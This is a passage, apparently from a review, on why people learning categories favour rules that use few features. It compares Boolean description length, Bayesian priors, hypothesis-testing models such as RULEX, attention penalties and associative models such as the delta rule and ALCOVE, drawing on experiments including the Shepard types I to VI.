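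Formula length also depends on which connectives the formula may use. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to allow "and", "or" and "not" but exclude "exclusive or", the pattern in Type II. Shafat and Levin (2012), in *Recognition vs Reverse Engineering in Boolean Concepts Learning*, list the lengths when "exclusive or" is allowed. Type VI's formula drops from ten mentions to three, making it shorter than Type III's, although people find Type VI the hardest of the six types.

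Two other measures rate a category as simpler when a learner can ignore some of its features. Vigo's measure, from 2009, switches one feature at a time in every member and finds the share of the results that are still members. In Type II, switching size leaves all four in the category, while switching shape or colour leaves none. In Type III, switching any feature leaves half. Vigo squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root, then divides the number of members by one plus the result. This gives 2 for Type II and about 2.1 for Type III. The measure explained 64 percent of the variance for the 41 categories, but only 42 percent when Vigo included the reversed versions.

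In *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014) instead measure how uncertain the category remains once a learner knows some of an object's features. They add up the uncertainty left when the learner knows no features, the most informative single feature, the most informative pair, and so on. In both Type II and Type III, a learner who knows no features has one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin flip. In Type II, the best single feature still leaves one bit and the best pair leaves none, for a total of 2. In Type III, the best single feature leaves 0.81 bits and the best pair 0.5, for a total of 2.31.

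| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Formula length, Feldman | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Formula length, corrected | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Formula length with "exclusive or", Shafat and Levin | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Members and switched features, Vigo | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Uncertainty left by the best features, Pape and colleagues | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

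The last two measures both reproduce the classic order because Type II has a feature that the learner can ignore. This suggests that the number of relevant features matters in its own right, not only because it affects the length of the formula. Six categories are a small sample, though, and the order is less secure than it once seemed. Pape and colleagues cite experiments in which Type II was no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules. They also note that the classic order holds only for adults and for features that are easy to separate.

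Another objection to the shortest-description view comes from how people describe rules. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which participants worked out how three switches controlled a light and then put the rule into words. Only 2 percent of the descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas. Most listed alternatives, and many used expressions that Boolean logic lacks, such as "in the same position". One category that every theory classed as difficult was easy, because people noticed that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. The shortest Boolean formula for that rule contains six mentions of the switches.

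A defender of short descriptions can reply that people compress categories in a richer language, one with words for "all" and "same". That may well be true, but any category has a short description in a language with a word for it, so the theory predicts nothing until its supporters specify which language people use.

### Short descriptions as prior probabilities

A hypothesis with a high prior probability can have a short description if the learner chooses a code that suits the prior. This connects the search for short descriptions to Bayes' rule.

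Suppose objects have ten two-valued features, and a learner thinks the right rule is as likely to depend on two features as on one. There are 20 one-feature rules, which share half of the prior weight, so each has a probability of 1/40. There are 45 pairs of features, each with ten rules that need both features, which makes 450 two-feature rules. These share the other half, so each has a probability of 1/900. Every one-feature rule therefore starts out 22.5 times as probable as every two-feature rule.

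The learner in this example gives each two-feature rule less weight only because there are more two-feature rules to share the same half of the probability, not because it believes the true rule is more likely to use one feature than two. Statisticians call this kind of penalty an Occam factor. It arises because a more flexible class of hypotheses has to spread its probability over more possibilities.

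Examples rule out some candidates, but they don't change the 22.5 to 1 ratio between a one-feature rule and a two-feature rule that both still fit. Suppose the remaining candidates are "the red ones" and 20 two-feature rules, about as many as five random examples would leave on average. The probability of "the red ones" is then 22.5/42.5, or 53 percent. If the learner had given all 470 rules equal weight at the start, the probability would be 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

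In information theory, an ideal code uses log₂(1/P) bits for a possibility with probability P. In this example, a one-feature rule takes 5.3 bits: 1 to indicate that a single feature is relevant and 4.3 to pick out one of the 20 rules. A two-feature rule takes 9.8 bits. The rule with the highest prior probability therefore has the shortest code. The statistical guarantee for weighted hypotheses uses the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm.

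This code gives all two-feature rules the same length. "Black and square" takes 9.8 bits, and so does "black squares and white triangles", although their Boolean complexities are 2 and 4. So a preference for short descriptions may be a preference for few features, few mentions of features, or something else, depending on the code.

### A grammar for rules

Goodman and colleagues make the code explicit in a model called Rational Rules, where a grammar generates hypotheses much as a grammar in linguistics generates sentences. It starts from a single symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with feature values or with combinations of smaller rules. Each replacement has a probability, and the prior probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the replacements that build it. Longer rules take more replacements, so the prior falls roughly exponentially with length.

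A simplified grammar illustrates this. Suppose a rule is a single feature value half the time, two smaller rules joined by "and" a quarter of the time, and two joined by "or" the remaining quarter. With three two-valued features, there are six values, all equally likely. The probability of "black" is then 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/12. The probability of "black and square" is 1/4 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/576. Each additional mention of a value makes a rule 48 times less probable, and the shortest formula for Type II has a probability of about one in 1.3 million.

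Goodman and colleagues' model also assumes a small chance that any example is an outlier, which the learner should ignore, so each example that a rule gets wrong lowers the probability of the data under that rule by a constant factor. If that factor is 20, a learner with the simplified grammar would still prefer "black" to "black and square" after one example that fits only the longer rule. After two such examples, the combined factor is 400, which exceeds the factor of 48 favouring the shorter rule, and the learner would switch. RULEX can also settle on an imperfect rule, but it memorises the exceptions instead of ignoring them.

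Types II and III are equally probable under the simplified grammar because their shortest formulas both have four mentions. The tie disappears if the learner doesn't know in advance how often rules use each feature, because each mention of a feature then makes another mention of it more likely. If the learner starts with no opinion about how often each feature occurs, the Type II formula, which uses two features twice each, is twice as probable as the Type III formula, which uses all three. A prior over formulas can therefore favour few features as well as few mentions.

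Goodman and colleagues found that their model matched people's judgments in several well-known experiments, for individuals as well as on average, and in a new set of categories with seven features. The model also explains why people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, a pattern psychologists had often taken as evidence against rules. A learner who is unsure which of several strict rules is right will be more confident about objects that most of those rules include.

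The model describes what an ideal learner should conclude, but does not explain how a person would search through so many formulas. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird note that several theories based on quite different mechanisms also predict the order of Types I to VI, so this success does not favor the model over those theories.

### A bias that persists when it costs something

A stronger test of the Bayesian account is to measure how heavily people penalise flexible explanations and compare that with the ideal penalty. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, using preregistered experiments on visual judgment. Participants saw ten red dots and two black shapes, one in the upper half of the screen and one in the lower. The computer had picked one shape at random, picked a hidden point on it, and scattered the dots around that point. Participants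 had to say which shape the dots came from.

In one version, the choice was between a single point and a line. The point has no dimensions and the line has one, because a flower on the line could grow anywhere along it. Suppose the dots are centred halfway between the point and the middle of the line. Someone who compares distances would have no preference. An ideal Bayesian learner would favour the point, because it averages over all the positions on the line, and most of them fit the dots less well than the closest one does. If the line's length equals the standard deviation of the scatter, the point is about 1.4 times as probable.

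Three other versions tested the length of a line, how it curves around the dots, and whether the best-fitting position is at its end. About 50 people took part in each version. Each person completed 500 trials and got feedback only after every hundred. Piasini and colleagues estimated how strongly each kind of complexity affected participants' choices, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the ideal penalty.

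| Kind of complexity | When asked for the source of the dots | When asked for the closer shape |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best fit at the end of a line | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Length | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People reacted to all four kinds of complexity, but they penalised the extra dimension almost five times as heavily as they should have and barely reacted to length. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people may rely most on the kinds of complexity that are easiest to judge, such as the difference between a point and a line, which anyone can see at a glance. This hints that limited capacity shapes the bias even where the bias is statistically sound.

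The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 201 new participants had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. Complexity is irrelevant to that question, so a bias towards the simpler shape can only cause errors. The participants showed much the same bias anyway. Artificial neural networks trained on the second task showed almost none, while networks trained on the first came close to the ideal penalties. People evidently have the bias even when it doesn't help. It helped little even in the first experiment, where an ideal learner would have got only about five more answers right in 500 than someone who went by distance alone.

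A peer reviewer of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* doubted that sensitivity to these quantities amounts to a preference for simpler shapes, and worried that the results might apply only to the four pairs of shapes used. Piasini and colleagues replied that people chose the simpler shape more often even when both were equally far from the dots. They added that two of the four kinds of complexity varied from trial to trial, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing. Another reviewer thought people were unlikely to calculate such penalties on the fly and asked whether simple heuristics could approximate them, a question Piasini and colleagues left for later work.

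The dimensions in these experiments are properties of shapes, not features of the objects in a category. A two-feature rule resembles the line in being one of many possibilities, but participants never had to find a rule or decide which features mattered. The results therefore support a general sensitivity to flexibility more directly than they support a bias toward few features.

Even the general claim has exceptions. In *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection*, participants chose between predictive models and could see the data used to fit them. They gave too little weight to complexity and often preferred models that overfitted, or followed noise in the data too closely. The results may differ because people were judging different things. A line of possible flower positions leaves the exact source of the dots uncertain, whereas a fitted model makes definite predictions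 and may look impressive just because it passes close to the data.

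## The case that a limited mind tests one feature at a time

According to a third explanation, the few-feature bias comes from limited attention and memory. An ideal Bayesian learner weighs every hypothesis at once, but people can't, so they keep one hypothesis in mind, try it on the next few objects and replace it when it fails. They start with one-feature rules because these are the easiest to remember and check, not because they believe the true rule is simple.

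### All-or-none learning

In the early 1960s, the psychologists Frank Restle, Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso turned this idea into a mathematical theory. The learner picks a feature, favoring more noticeable ones, and classifies by it until making a mistake, then picks again. If the learner picks the relevant feature with probability c, each mistake has probability c of being the last, and the average number of mistakes is 1/c. With five equally noticeable features, one of them relevant, the average is five. The theory assumed that learners don't remember which features have failed, so they might pick the same wrong one again straight away. A learner who never retried a failed feature would make three mistakes on average.

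Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, showed that this kind of theory predicts no sign of learning in a person's answers before the last mistake. A group's average still rises smoothly, because people solve the problem at different times. To test the prediction, researchers line up each person's answers by the last mistake and examine the answers before it. Trabasso and Bower (1964), in *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, report that in several earlier studies accuracy stayed at 50 percent, the level of guessing, until the solution. According to *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task*, the theory matched most of the data from children, but they usually showed a small improvement shortly before they reached the solution.

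Trabasso and Bower's experiment used a problem with two relevant features. Orange circles belonged to category 1, orange triangles to 2, blue circles to 3 and blue triangles to 4, while three other features were irrelevant. Forty students learned the whole problem. Another 40 had to learn only the colour part, because the experimenters told them how shape worked, and the last 40 had to learn only the shape part. If people treat the two features as separate problems, someone who is right about colour 80 percent of the time and about shape 70 percent of the time should choose the right category 56 percent of the time. Multiplying the accuracies of the two part-problem groups predicted 18.37 mistakes per student on the whole problem, and the students who learned it made an average of 18.65.

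This shows that people can split some two-feature problems into a pair of one-feature problems. It doesn't prove that the students tested one feature at a time, because they may have worked on both at once. People can't split a Type II problem this way, because neither feature narrows down the category by itself.

### Some memory after all

Researchers soon abandoned the assumption that people don't remember failed hypotheses. In *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, Trabasso and Bower (1966) asked 220 students to classify cards that varied in five features, including the shape of a figure and the position of a dot.

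| What determined the label | Average number of mistakes | Estimated chance that a mistake was the last |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 5.87 | 16.4% |
| Dot position | 10.13 | 9.5% |
| Shape and dot position, which always agreed | 4.14 | 23.9% |
| Shape or dot position, secretly switched | 6.75 | 13.5% |

The theory did well when shape and dot position always agreed. A student could then solve the problem by picking either one, so the chance that a given mistake was the last should be 16.4 plus 9.5, or 25.9 percent, close to the estimate of 23.9 percent.

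In the group with secret switches, the experimenter called every second mistake "correct" and changed the relevant feature to fit the student's answer. The table leaves out these mistakes because the students didn't know about them. Suppose shape is relevant and a student has just heard "wrong". The student will not hear "wrong" again after picking either shape, which is already relevant, or dot position, which becomes relevant at the next wrong answer. For a learner with no memory, this problem is exactly as easy as the one where both features always agree, but the students found it much harder.

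Trabasso and Bower concluded that people remember a little. After a mistake, people compare the object with the previous one and set aside any feature that can't account for both labels. For example, if both objects were red but had different labels, they set aside colour. After a few more mistakes, they forget this and consider colour again. When the experimenter secretly switches the relevant feature, a student may set aside dot position just before it becomes relevant. This revised theory fitted the results.

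### Reading a hypothesis from blank trials

The psychologist Marvin Levine studied the search more directly in an experiment published in 1966. Participants saw two letters side by side and had to work out which value of which feature marked the correct one. On most trials, which Levine called blank trials, the experimenter didn't say whether the choice was right. People have no reason to change their hypothesis without feedback, so the experimenter can infer it from their choices on a few blank trials.

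Suppose the letter on the left is a large black X, a small black T, a large white T and a small white X on four successive trials, and the letter on the right always has the opposite size, color and shape. Each one-feature hypothesis leads to a different sequence of choices.

| Hypothesis | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one on the left | left | left | left | left |
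| The black one | left | left | right | right |
| The large one | left | right | left | right |
| The X | left | right | right | left |

The four opposite hypotheses, such as "the white one", give the reverse choices. Eight of the 16 possible sequences therefore match a one-feature rule, and a person choosing at random would produce one of them half the time. Levine's participants produced one more than 90 percent of the time. They nearly always kept their hypothesis after hearing "right" and dropped it after hearing "wrong". Kenoyer (1970), in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*, cites Levine's study as the reason researchers stopped assuming that people choose afresh from all the hypotheses after each mistake. Kenoyer adds that the procedure was unusual because Levine had fixed the feedback in advance.

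These experiments are good evidence that people can hold one hypothesis at a time, but weaker evidence that they prefer one-feature rules, because a one-feature rule was the right answer in nearly all of them. In *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, Schlag-Rey and Suppes used a more complex task and found signs that people choose from groups of related hypotheses, which is more organised than picking a feature at random.

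### RULEX on a Type V problem

In 1994, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley extended the theory to categories that no one-feature rule fits perfectly, in a model called RULEX. Type V is a good problem to try it on by hand. The squares are in category A and the triangles in B, except that the small white square and the small white triangle swap categories.

| Features used | Objects classified correctly by the best rule |
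|---|---|
| Shape | 6 of 8 |
| Colour | 4 of 8 |
| Size | 4 of 8 |
| Shape and colour | 6 of 8 |
| Shape and size | 6 of 8 |
| Colour and size | 4 of 8 |

The simulated learner first looks for a perfect one-feature rule. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993) describes default settings in which a rule has to work for twice as many trials as there are objects, which is 16 trials here. The one-feature rules for all three features fail well before that.

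The learner then tries the features again with a lower standard. Each rule gets at least eight trials and then must stay above about 60 percent correct. If every object appears once in each eight trials, colour and size score 50 percent, and the learner drops them. Shape scores 75 percent and will usually last 16 trials, at which point it has to pass a stricter test.

Learners differ in how accurate a rule must be before they accept it. One who requires 70 percent accuracy adopts the shape rule permanently, while one who requires 80 percent rejects it and starts testing pairs of features. As the table shows, no pair does better than shape alone, so the stricter learner ends up memorising objects without a rule. In Type V, rejecting a rough one-feature rule therefore makes the problem harder.

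Suppose the learner who adopted "squares in A, triangles in B" sees the small white square and gets it wrong. The exception it stores always includes shape, because the failed rule used it, but includes colour and size only by chance. If the chance is one half for each, four versions are equally likely: "squares are in B", "white squares are in B", "small squares are in B" and "small white squares are in B". Only the last is correct. Each of the others will soon cause a mistake on another square, and the learner will delete it. The learner may also fail to store the correct version, and then has to wait for the small white square to appear again. It goes through the same process for the small white triangle. Once the learner has stored both exceptions, it checks them before applying the rule and classifies all eight objects correctly.

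### What averages hide

In Type V, shape is the only feature that makes a good rough rule. Many other problems have several such features, and for these RULEX predicts that different people will adopt different rules. Palmeri and Nosofsky tested this prediction on 227 students, who learned to sort nine drawings of rocketships by planet. The rocketships varied in wing, nose, porthole and tail, and no simple rule worked perfectly. The students then classified seven new rocketships without feedback.

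The students who had learned the categories best put one of the new rocketships in category A 59 percent of the time. This average could mean that most of them were unsure, but it could also come from a mixture of confident students using different rules, since a rule based on the first feature put that rocketship in A and a rule based on the third put it in B.

The full set of answers points to such a mixture. There are 128 ways to classify seven objects into two categories, but the students used only 31 of them, and three were especially common. Two of these exactly matched a rule based on one feature, either the first or the third. The remaining one matched the answers someone would give by comparing each new rocketship with the ones they remembered. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had used simple rules, and others said they had memorised the rocketships.

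RULEX predicted the two rule-based patterns too often and barely predicted the other pattern. ALCOVE, a model that classifies by similarity to remembered objects, had the opposite problem. RULEX accounted for 68 percent of the variance in how common the patterns were, and ALCOVE for 51 percent. Both had fitted the averages almost perfectly, so averages alone could not have distinguished the models.

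Memory tests provide further evidence that people learn rules with exceptions. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, report that after learning categories, people recognise the exceptions to a rule better than the objects that follow it. But Nosofsky and Palmeri don't regard RULEX as complete, and they expect a full theory to combine rules with memory for individual objects.

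### Deciding on the first feature that separates the options

Elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, is a similar shortcut for choosing between options. A person picks a desirable property, rules out every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other properties until one option is left. The person is more likely to pick important properties first.

Suppose someone choosing between three flats gives a weight of 3 to being near a station, 2 to quiet and 1 to having a balcony.

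| | Near a station | Quiet | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | yes | yes | no |
| Flat B | yes | no | yes |
| Flat C | no | yes | yes |

With probability 3/6, the person considers the station first, which rules out Flat C. Flats A and B differ in quiet and balcony, so with probability 2/3 the person considers quiet next and takes Flat A. Across all possible orders, the person takes Flat A 58 percent of the time, Flat B 27 percent and Flat C 15 percent.

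Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, is a method for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two flats has the higher rent. A person using it checks one feature at a time, in a fixed order that starts with the most reliable, and stops at the first feature that differs between the two. For example, the person might check first whether each flat is near a station and then whether it is quiet. If Flats A and B are both near a station but only Flat A is quiet, the person guesses that Flat A has the higher rent. Ten further features in favour of Flat B would not change the guess, because the person never checks them.

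Both methods save effort by using few features in each decision, but they don't necessarily lead to a hypothesis with few features. Someone who uses take-the-best to compare many pairs of flats will sometimes decide by the station, sometimes by quiet and sometimes by the balcony, so their guesses overall depend on all three features. A limit on how much people can consider at once therefore explains one-feature decisions more directly than it explains a preference for one-feature rules.

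### Attention at a price

A limit on attention can also favour few features even if the learner tests no rules. *The quest for simplicity in human learning* (Galdo, Weichart and colleagues, 2022) examines models that classify objects by their similarity to remembered ones and set how much attention each feature gets. After each answer, the models increase attention to a feature if more attention to it would have made the right answer more likely.

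Galdo and colleagues added the two penalties that Andrew Ng had compared in machine learning. One removes a fixed amount of attention from every feature on each trial, which eliminates weak features. The other removes attention in proportion to how much each feature has. If colour and shape always agree, then once colour gets most of the attention, shape adds little and the fixed penalty eliminates it, although it is just as informative. Matsuka and Corter found in 2008 that people do tend to rely on a single feature when several are equally informative, even though a learner who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to ignore the others.

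Galdo and colleagues fitted nine versions of the model to the choices and eye movements of 117 people in four experiments. In each experiment, the best version favoured few features and made features compete for attention. In a fifth experiment, 23 people learned a Type VI problem and then Types I and II. A version that limited the total amount of attention did best in that experiment, and one that limited the number of features was a close second. Over all five experiments, the version with competition and a penalty on the number of features did best.

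In simulations of Types I to VI, a learner with this penalty took longer to reach high accuracy than one without it, but eventually caught up. With only three features, there is little to gain from ignoring some of them. Galdo and colleagues suggest that the penalty could help when objects have many features.

They also point out that a strong penalty can have more than one cause. A person may have poor working memory, or the task may make some features easy to ignore, for instance by placing them far apart on the screen. They propose giving the same people several tasks to see whether each person's penalty stays the same across them.

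### Starting with what worked last time

If the simplicity bias comes from the order in which people try rules, recent experience should affect which features they try first. Psychologists have tested this with problems in which two rules fit all the examples, each using its own features. How a person classifies new objects then shows which rule they found.

In an experiment of this kind, 100 people solved six problems online. Three of the problems pitted a short rule on two features against a much longer rule on three. Of the 300 answers, 280 followed the short rule and two followed the long one. In the final problem, both rules used two features and had the same form, but one used the pair that had worked in the previous problem. The average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 (using only the new pair) to 1 (using only the familiar pair).

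Both rules had the same number of features and the same length, so neither property can explain this preference. A search that starts with the most recently successful features can explain it, but so could Bayesian learning, if people come to believe over successive problems that certain features tend to matter. If reusing features saves effort, people who did so should have learned faster, but the experiment gave no clear evidence of this.

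### Simplicity that is cheap to compute

Finding the shortest description of a category can take a lot of computation, so a learner with limited capacity probably needs a measure of simplicity that is easier to compute. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when they are also easier to process.

Rubino, Dayan and Wu (2026), in *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, compared several measures in a maze experiment. The 66 participants had to find a hidden path by moving left, right or up, and learned after each move whether it was correct. They knew that each path combined two short sequences of moves, A and B, in an order such as ABABABAB. They had only 20 seconds for half of the mazes.

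A measure that Rubino and colleagues call fragment simplicity best predicted participants' accuracy. It counts the repetitions and mirror images in every stretch of a sequence, so AABAB followed by A scores higher than AABAB followed by B. Anyone can notice such fragments without finding the best description of the whole sequence. The measure predicted accuracy better than the length of the shortest description in a formal language, and better than a standard method of data compression.

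When participants had to choose between A and B, they favoured whichever made the order simpler. This didn't make them more accurate, because the mazes included complicated orders as well as simple ones, but people with a stronger bias chose faster. In another experiment, 60 people navigated paths with no such structure and still favoured moves that made the path simpler, although this bias neither helped nor hurt them.

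The maze results suggest that people use a kind of simplicity they can judge quickly. They don't show that people count features, because the mazes had no categories and no irrelevant features. Rubino and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether simple hypotheses come to mind first or whether people think of several and choose the simplest.

### Limit or belief?

Most of the evidence for limited capacity also fits a Bayesian explanation, because testing simple hypotheses first and believing they are more probable usually lead to the same choices. Even Levine's finding that people hold one hypothesis at a time doesn't rule out a Bayesian explanation. A learner could pick one hypothesis at random, with the probability given by Bayes' rule, and pick again whenever it fails. The average choices of many such learners would look like those of an ideal Bayesian who considers every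 hypothesis at once.

Changing how much people have to remember can separate the two explanations. If the bias comes from limited memory, it should weaken when all the past examples stay in view and strengthen when people do a second task at the same time. If it comes from a belief about which rules are likely, it should stay the same. In Rubino and colleagues' experiment, the time limit reduced accuracy from 74 to 69 percent but didn't change the bias toward simple orders. This counts against the idea that people fall back on simplicity only under pressure. Rubino and colleagues interpret it differently, as a sign that the bias takes so little effort that people can rely on it even in a hurry.

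Another test is to change how often simple hypotheses are right. After many problems in which two features always matter, people who rely on a belief that simple hypotheses are likely to be right should revise it, while people with limited capacity should still start with one feature. The evidence from the mazes is mixed. Participants who happened to get simpler paths early on had a stronger bias later, as a belief based on experience would predict, but 20 paths without any structure didn't get rid of the bias.

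The most direct test removes the search by showing people a simple and a complicated hypothesis that fit equally well and asking which is more likely. People who favour simple rules only because they think of them first should have no preference. Piasini and Liu's experiments with dots come close, since both candidate shapes were on the screen throughout. People still favoured the simpler shape, which the order of a search can't explain.

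## The case that simple patterns come first without a search through rules

According to the fourth explanation, a learner can come to favour patterns with few features without holding any hypotheses. Someone who adjusts associations after each example never considers whether the rule is "squares go in A", but may come to act as if it were, because more of the examples are relevant to simple patterns than to complicated ones.

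### Adding up single features

The simplest learner of this kind follows the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described in 1960. Like the Perceptron, it gives every feature a weight and adds the weights up, but it changes them by more when its guess is further off. Code square, black and large as +1, triangle, white and small as −1, category A as +1 and category B as −1. The guess for an object is the sum of each weight times the object's code for that feature. After the learner hears the correct answer,

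change in a feature's weight = learning rate × (correct answer − guess) × the object's code for that feature.

Suppose the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the squares are in category A. The first object is a large black square. The guess is 0, the error is 1, and all three weights rise to 0.1. The second object is a small white square. The guess is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1, or −0.1, so the error is 1.1. The weight for shape rises to 0.21, while the weights for colour and size fall to −0.01. After two examples the learner relies almost entirely on shape, although it hasn't considered any rules.

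If all eight objects are equally common and the learning rate is small, each weight settles close to the feature's correlation with the category. This correlation is the share of objects whose two codes match, minus the share whose codes differ. In Type V, shape matches the category for six of the eight objects, so its correlation is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

| Type | Shape | Colour | Size | Part due to single features | Part due to pairs | Part due to all three |
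|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| III | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| IV | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| V | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last three columns come from correlating the category with the codes and their products, then squaring each correlation. The squares add up to 1. For example, the product of the shape and colour codes is +1 for black squares and white triangles and −1 for the other objects. In Type II, the squared correlation for this product is 1 and the others are 0.

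A learner that uses only single-feature correlations makes no progress on Types II and VI, but solves Type IV. People who learn this way should therefore find Type II as hard as Type VI, and Type IV easier than either. The classic order of difficulty, in which Type II is second easiest, counts against this prediction, but that order doesn't always hold.

Error correction can also make a learner ignore a feature it doesn't need. Suppose cue A has always come before outcome X, so A alone predicts X perfectly. If a new cue B then appears with A, there is no error left to correct, and B's weight stays at zero. Psychologists call this blocking. Kruschke (2009), in *Models of Attentional Learning*, describes an experimental design in which people first learn that A leads to X, and then see A and B together lead to X as often as C and D together lead to Y. When they later see B and D together, they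 strongly prefer Y, so they have evidently learned less about B than about D.

But the delta rule gives more weight to one feature here only because that feature appeared first. If A and B appear together from the beginning, each ends up with half the weight. The people Matsuka and Corter studied tended to settle on one feature instead.

### Why combinations take longer

To learn Type II, an associative learner needs a way to represent combinations of values. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower's 1988 configural-cue model has a weight for each of the six values, such as "black", each of the 12 pairs, such as "black square", and each of the eight complete objects. Each object activates seven of these 26 cues, and the delta rule adjusts their weights.

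The model has a bias towards few features only because simpler cues occur more often. It has no penalty for complexity. "Black" is present on half of the trials, "black square" on a quarter and "large black square" on an eighth, so the weights of simpler cues change more often. If all the cues have the same learning rate, the error in the single-feature part of a category shrinks three times as fast as the error in the part due to pairs, and nine times as fast as the error in the part due to all three features.

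This bias doesn't match people's, however. Nosofsky and colleagues report that late in learning, Type I is easiest for the model, followed by III, II, IV, V and VI. As the table shows, Types IV, V and VI are hardest because each has a part that depends on three features, and the model learns such parts last. Type III is easier than Type II because half of it depends on single features. Nosofsky and colleagues explain the result by counting the pairs that always go with category A. Type II has two, "black square" and "white triangle", while Type III has three, "small black", "large square" and "black square".

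People usually find Type II easier than Type III. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest this is because both useful pairs in Type II involve shape and colour, so a learner can stop attending to size. In Type III, each useful pair involves a different two features. The configural-cue model can't benefit from this because it treats "black" and "white" as unrelated cues, no more alike than "black" and "large".

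### Attention that follows the errors

The psychologist John Kruschke built a model around this missing ingredient. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a network that stores every object it meets and classifies new ones by their similarity to those in memory. Let d_ij be 0 if the current object and stored object j have the same value of feature i, and 1 if they differ. The similarity between the two objects is

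s_j = exp(−c × sum over features of α_i d_ij),

where α_i is the attention to feature i and c is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls. A difference in a feature that gets no attention doesn't reduce similarity at all. Each stored object has an association w_kj with each category k, and the total support for a category is

v_k = sum over stored objects of w_kj s_j.

The probability of choosing category k is exp(φv_k) divided by the sum of that expression over all categories. A larger φ raises the probability of choosing the category with the largest v_k.

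After each answer, the model changes both the associations and the attention in whatever direction reduces the squared error fastest. If t_k is the correct level of support for category k, the changes are

Δw_kj = λ_w (t_k − v_k) s_j

Δα_i = −λ_α c × sum over stored objects of [s_j d_ij × sum over categories of (t_k − v_k) w_kj],

where λ_w and λ_α are learning rates. The first equation is the delta rule applied to stored objects instead of features. In the second, a stored object matters only if it differs from the current one in feature i. If it supports the wrong category, attention to that feature rises, which makes the two objects less similar. If it supports the right one, attention falls. At the very start all the associations are zero, so attention doesn't change until the model has learned something about individual objects.

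Suppose the model has seen every object in a Type II problem equally often. Suppose also that every object supports its own category and counts against the other category with the same strength, and that each difference between two objects halves their similarity. The model then sees a large black square, which belongs to category A.

| Other stored objects | Category | Similarity to the large black square |
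|---|---|---|
| Small black square | A | 1/2 |
| Large white square | B | 1/2 |
| Large black triangle | B | 1/2 |
| Large white triangle | A | 1/4 |
| Small white square | B | 1/4 |
| Small black triangle | B | 1/4 |
| Small white triangle | A | 1/8 |

Four of these objects differ from it in size. The two in category A have a total similarity of 0.625 and the two in B have 0.5. On balance these objects support the right answer, so attention to size falls. Of the four that differ in shape, those in A total 0.375 and those in B 0.75, so attention to shape rises. The same is true of colour. Attention to shape and colour rises three times as fast as attention to size falls. Since every object in a Type II problem plays the same role, each further trial changes attention in the same direction.

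This can make Type II harder than Type IV for ALCOVE at first and easier later. While attention is equal, the large black square's similarity to members of A in Type II, including itself, exceeds its similarity to members of B by only 0.375. The average margin in Type IV is 0.875. If attention to size then falls to zero and attention to shape and colour doubles, the margin in Type II rises to 1.125. In Type IV no feature can be ignored, and doubling attention to all three raises the average margin only to 0.98.

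Nosofsky and colleagues fitted ALCOVE to the average errors of 120 students, using the same four parameter values for all six types. It accounted for 95.5 percent of the variance, compared with 87.5 percent for the configural-cue model. Without attention learning, ALCOVE accounted for only 85.3 percent and wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. When they gave the configural-cue model a form of attention to whole features, it put Types II and III in the right order, but the gap was far too small because the model still relied on the partly useful single features in Type III. Nosofsky and colleagues suggest that people may naturally attend to fewer cues and that a capacity limit might improve the model, so limited attention may be part of the explanation even without a search through rules.

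Kruschke tested the role of attention by switching people from a Type II problem to a one-feature rule. The new rule used a previously relevant feature for one group and the previously irrelevant feature for the other. Four objects changed category in each group, and no single feature had been correlated with the category before the switch. Kruschke reports that people found the new rule much easier when it used a previously relevant feature, as ALCOVE predicts. Single-feature correlations can't explain this advantage, but a search through rules could, because someone who tries recently successful features first would show it too.

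ALCOVE's preference for few features comes from its design, which gives each feature its own attention weight. The model can stretch differences in height or in brightness, but not differences along a diagonal that mixes the two. This makes it the opposite of a rotation-invariant learner, and it fits the experiment in *Dimensional Attention Learning in Model of Human Categorization*, where people learned categories defined by one feature much more easily than categories that combined two. Kruschke and Hullinger have offered a reason why such attention might have evolved. They simulated the evolution of learning networks, selecting only for the fewest errors over a lifetime, and the best networks could quickly move attention between cues.

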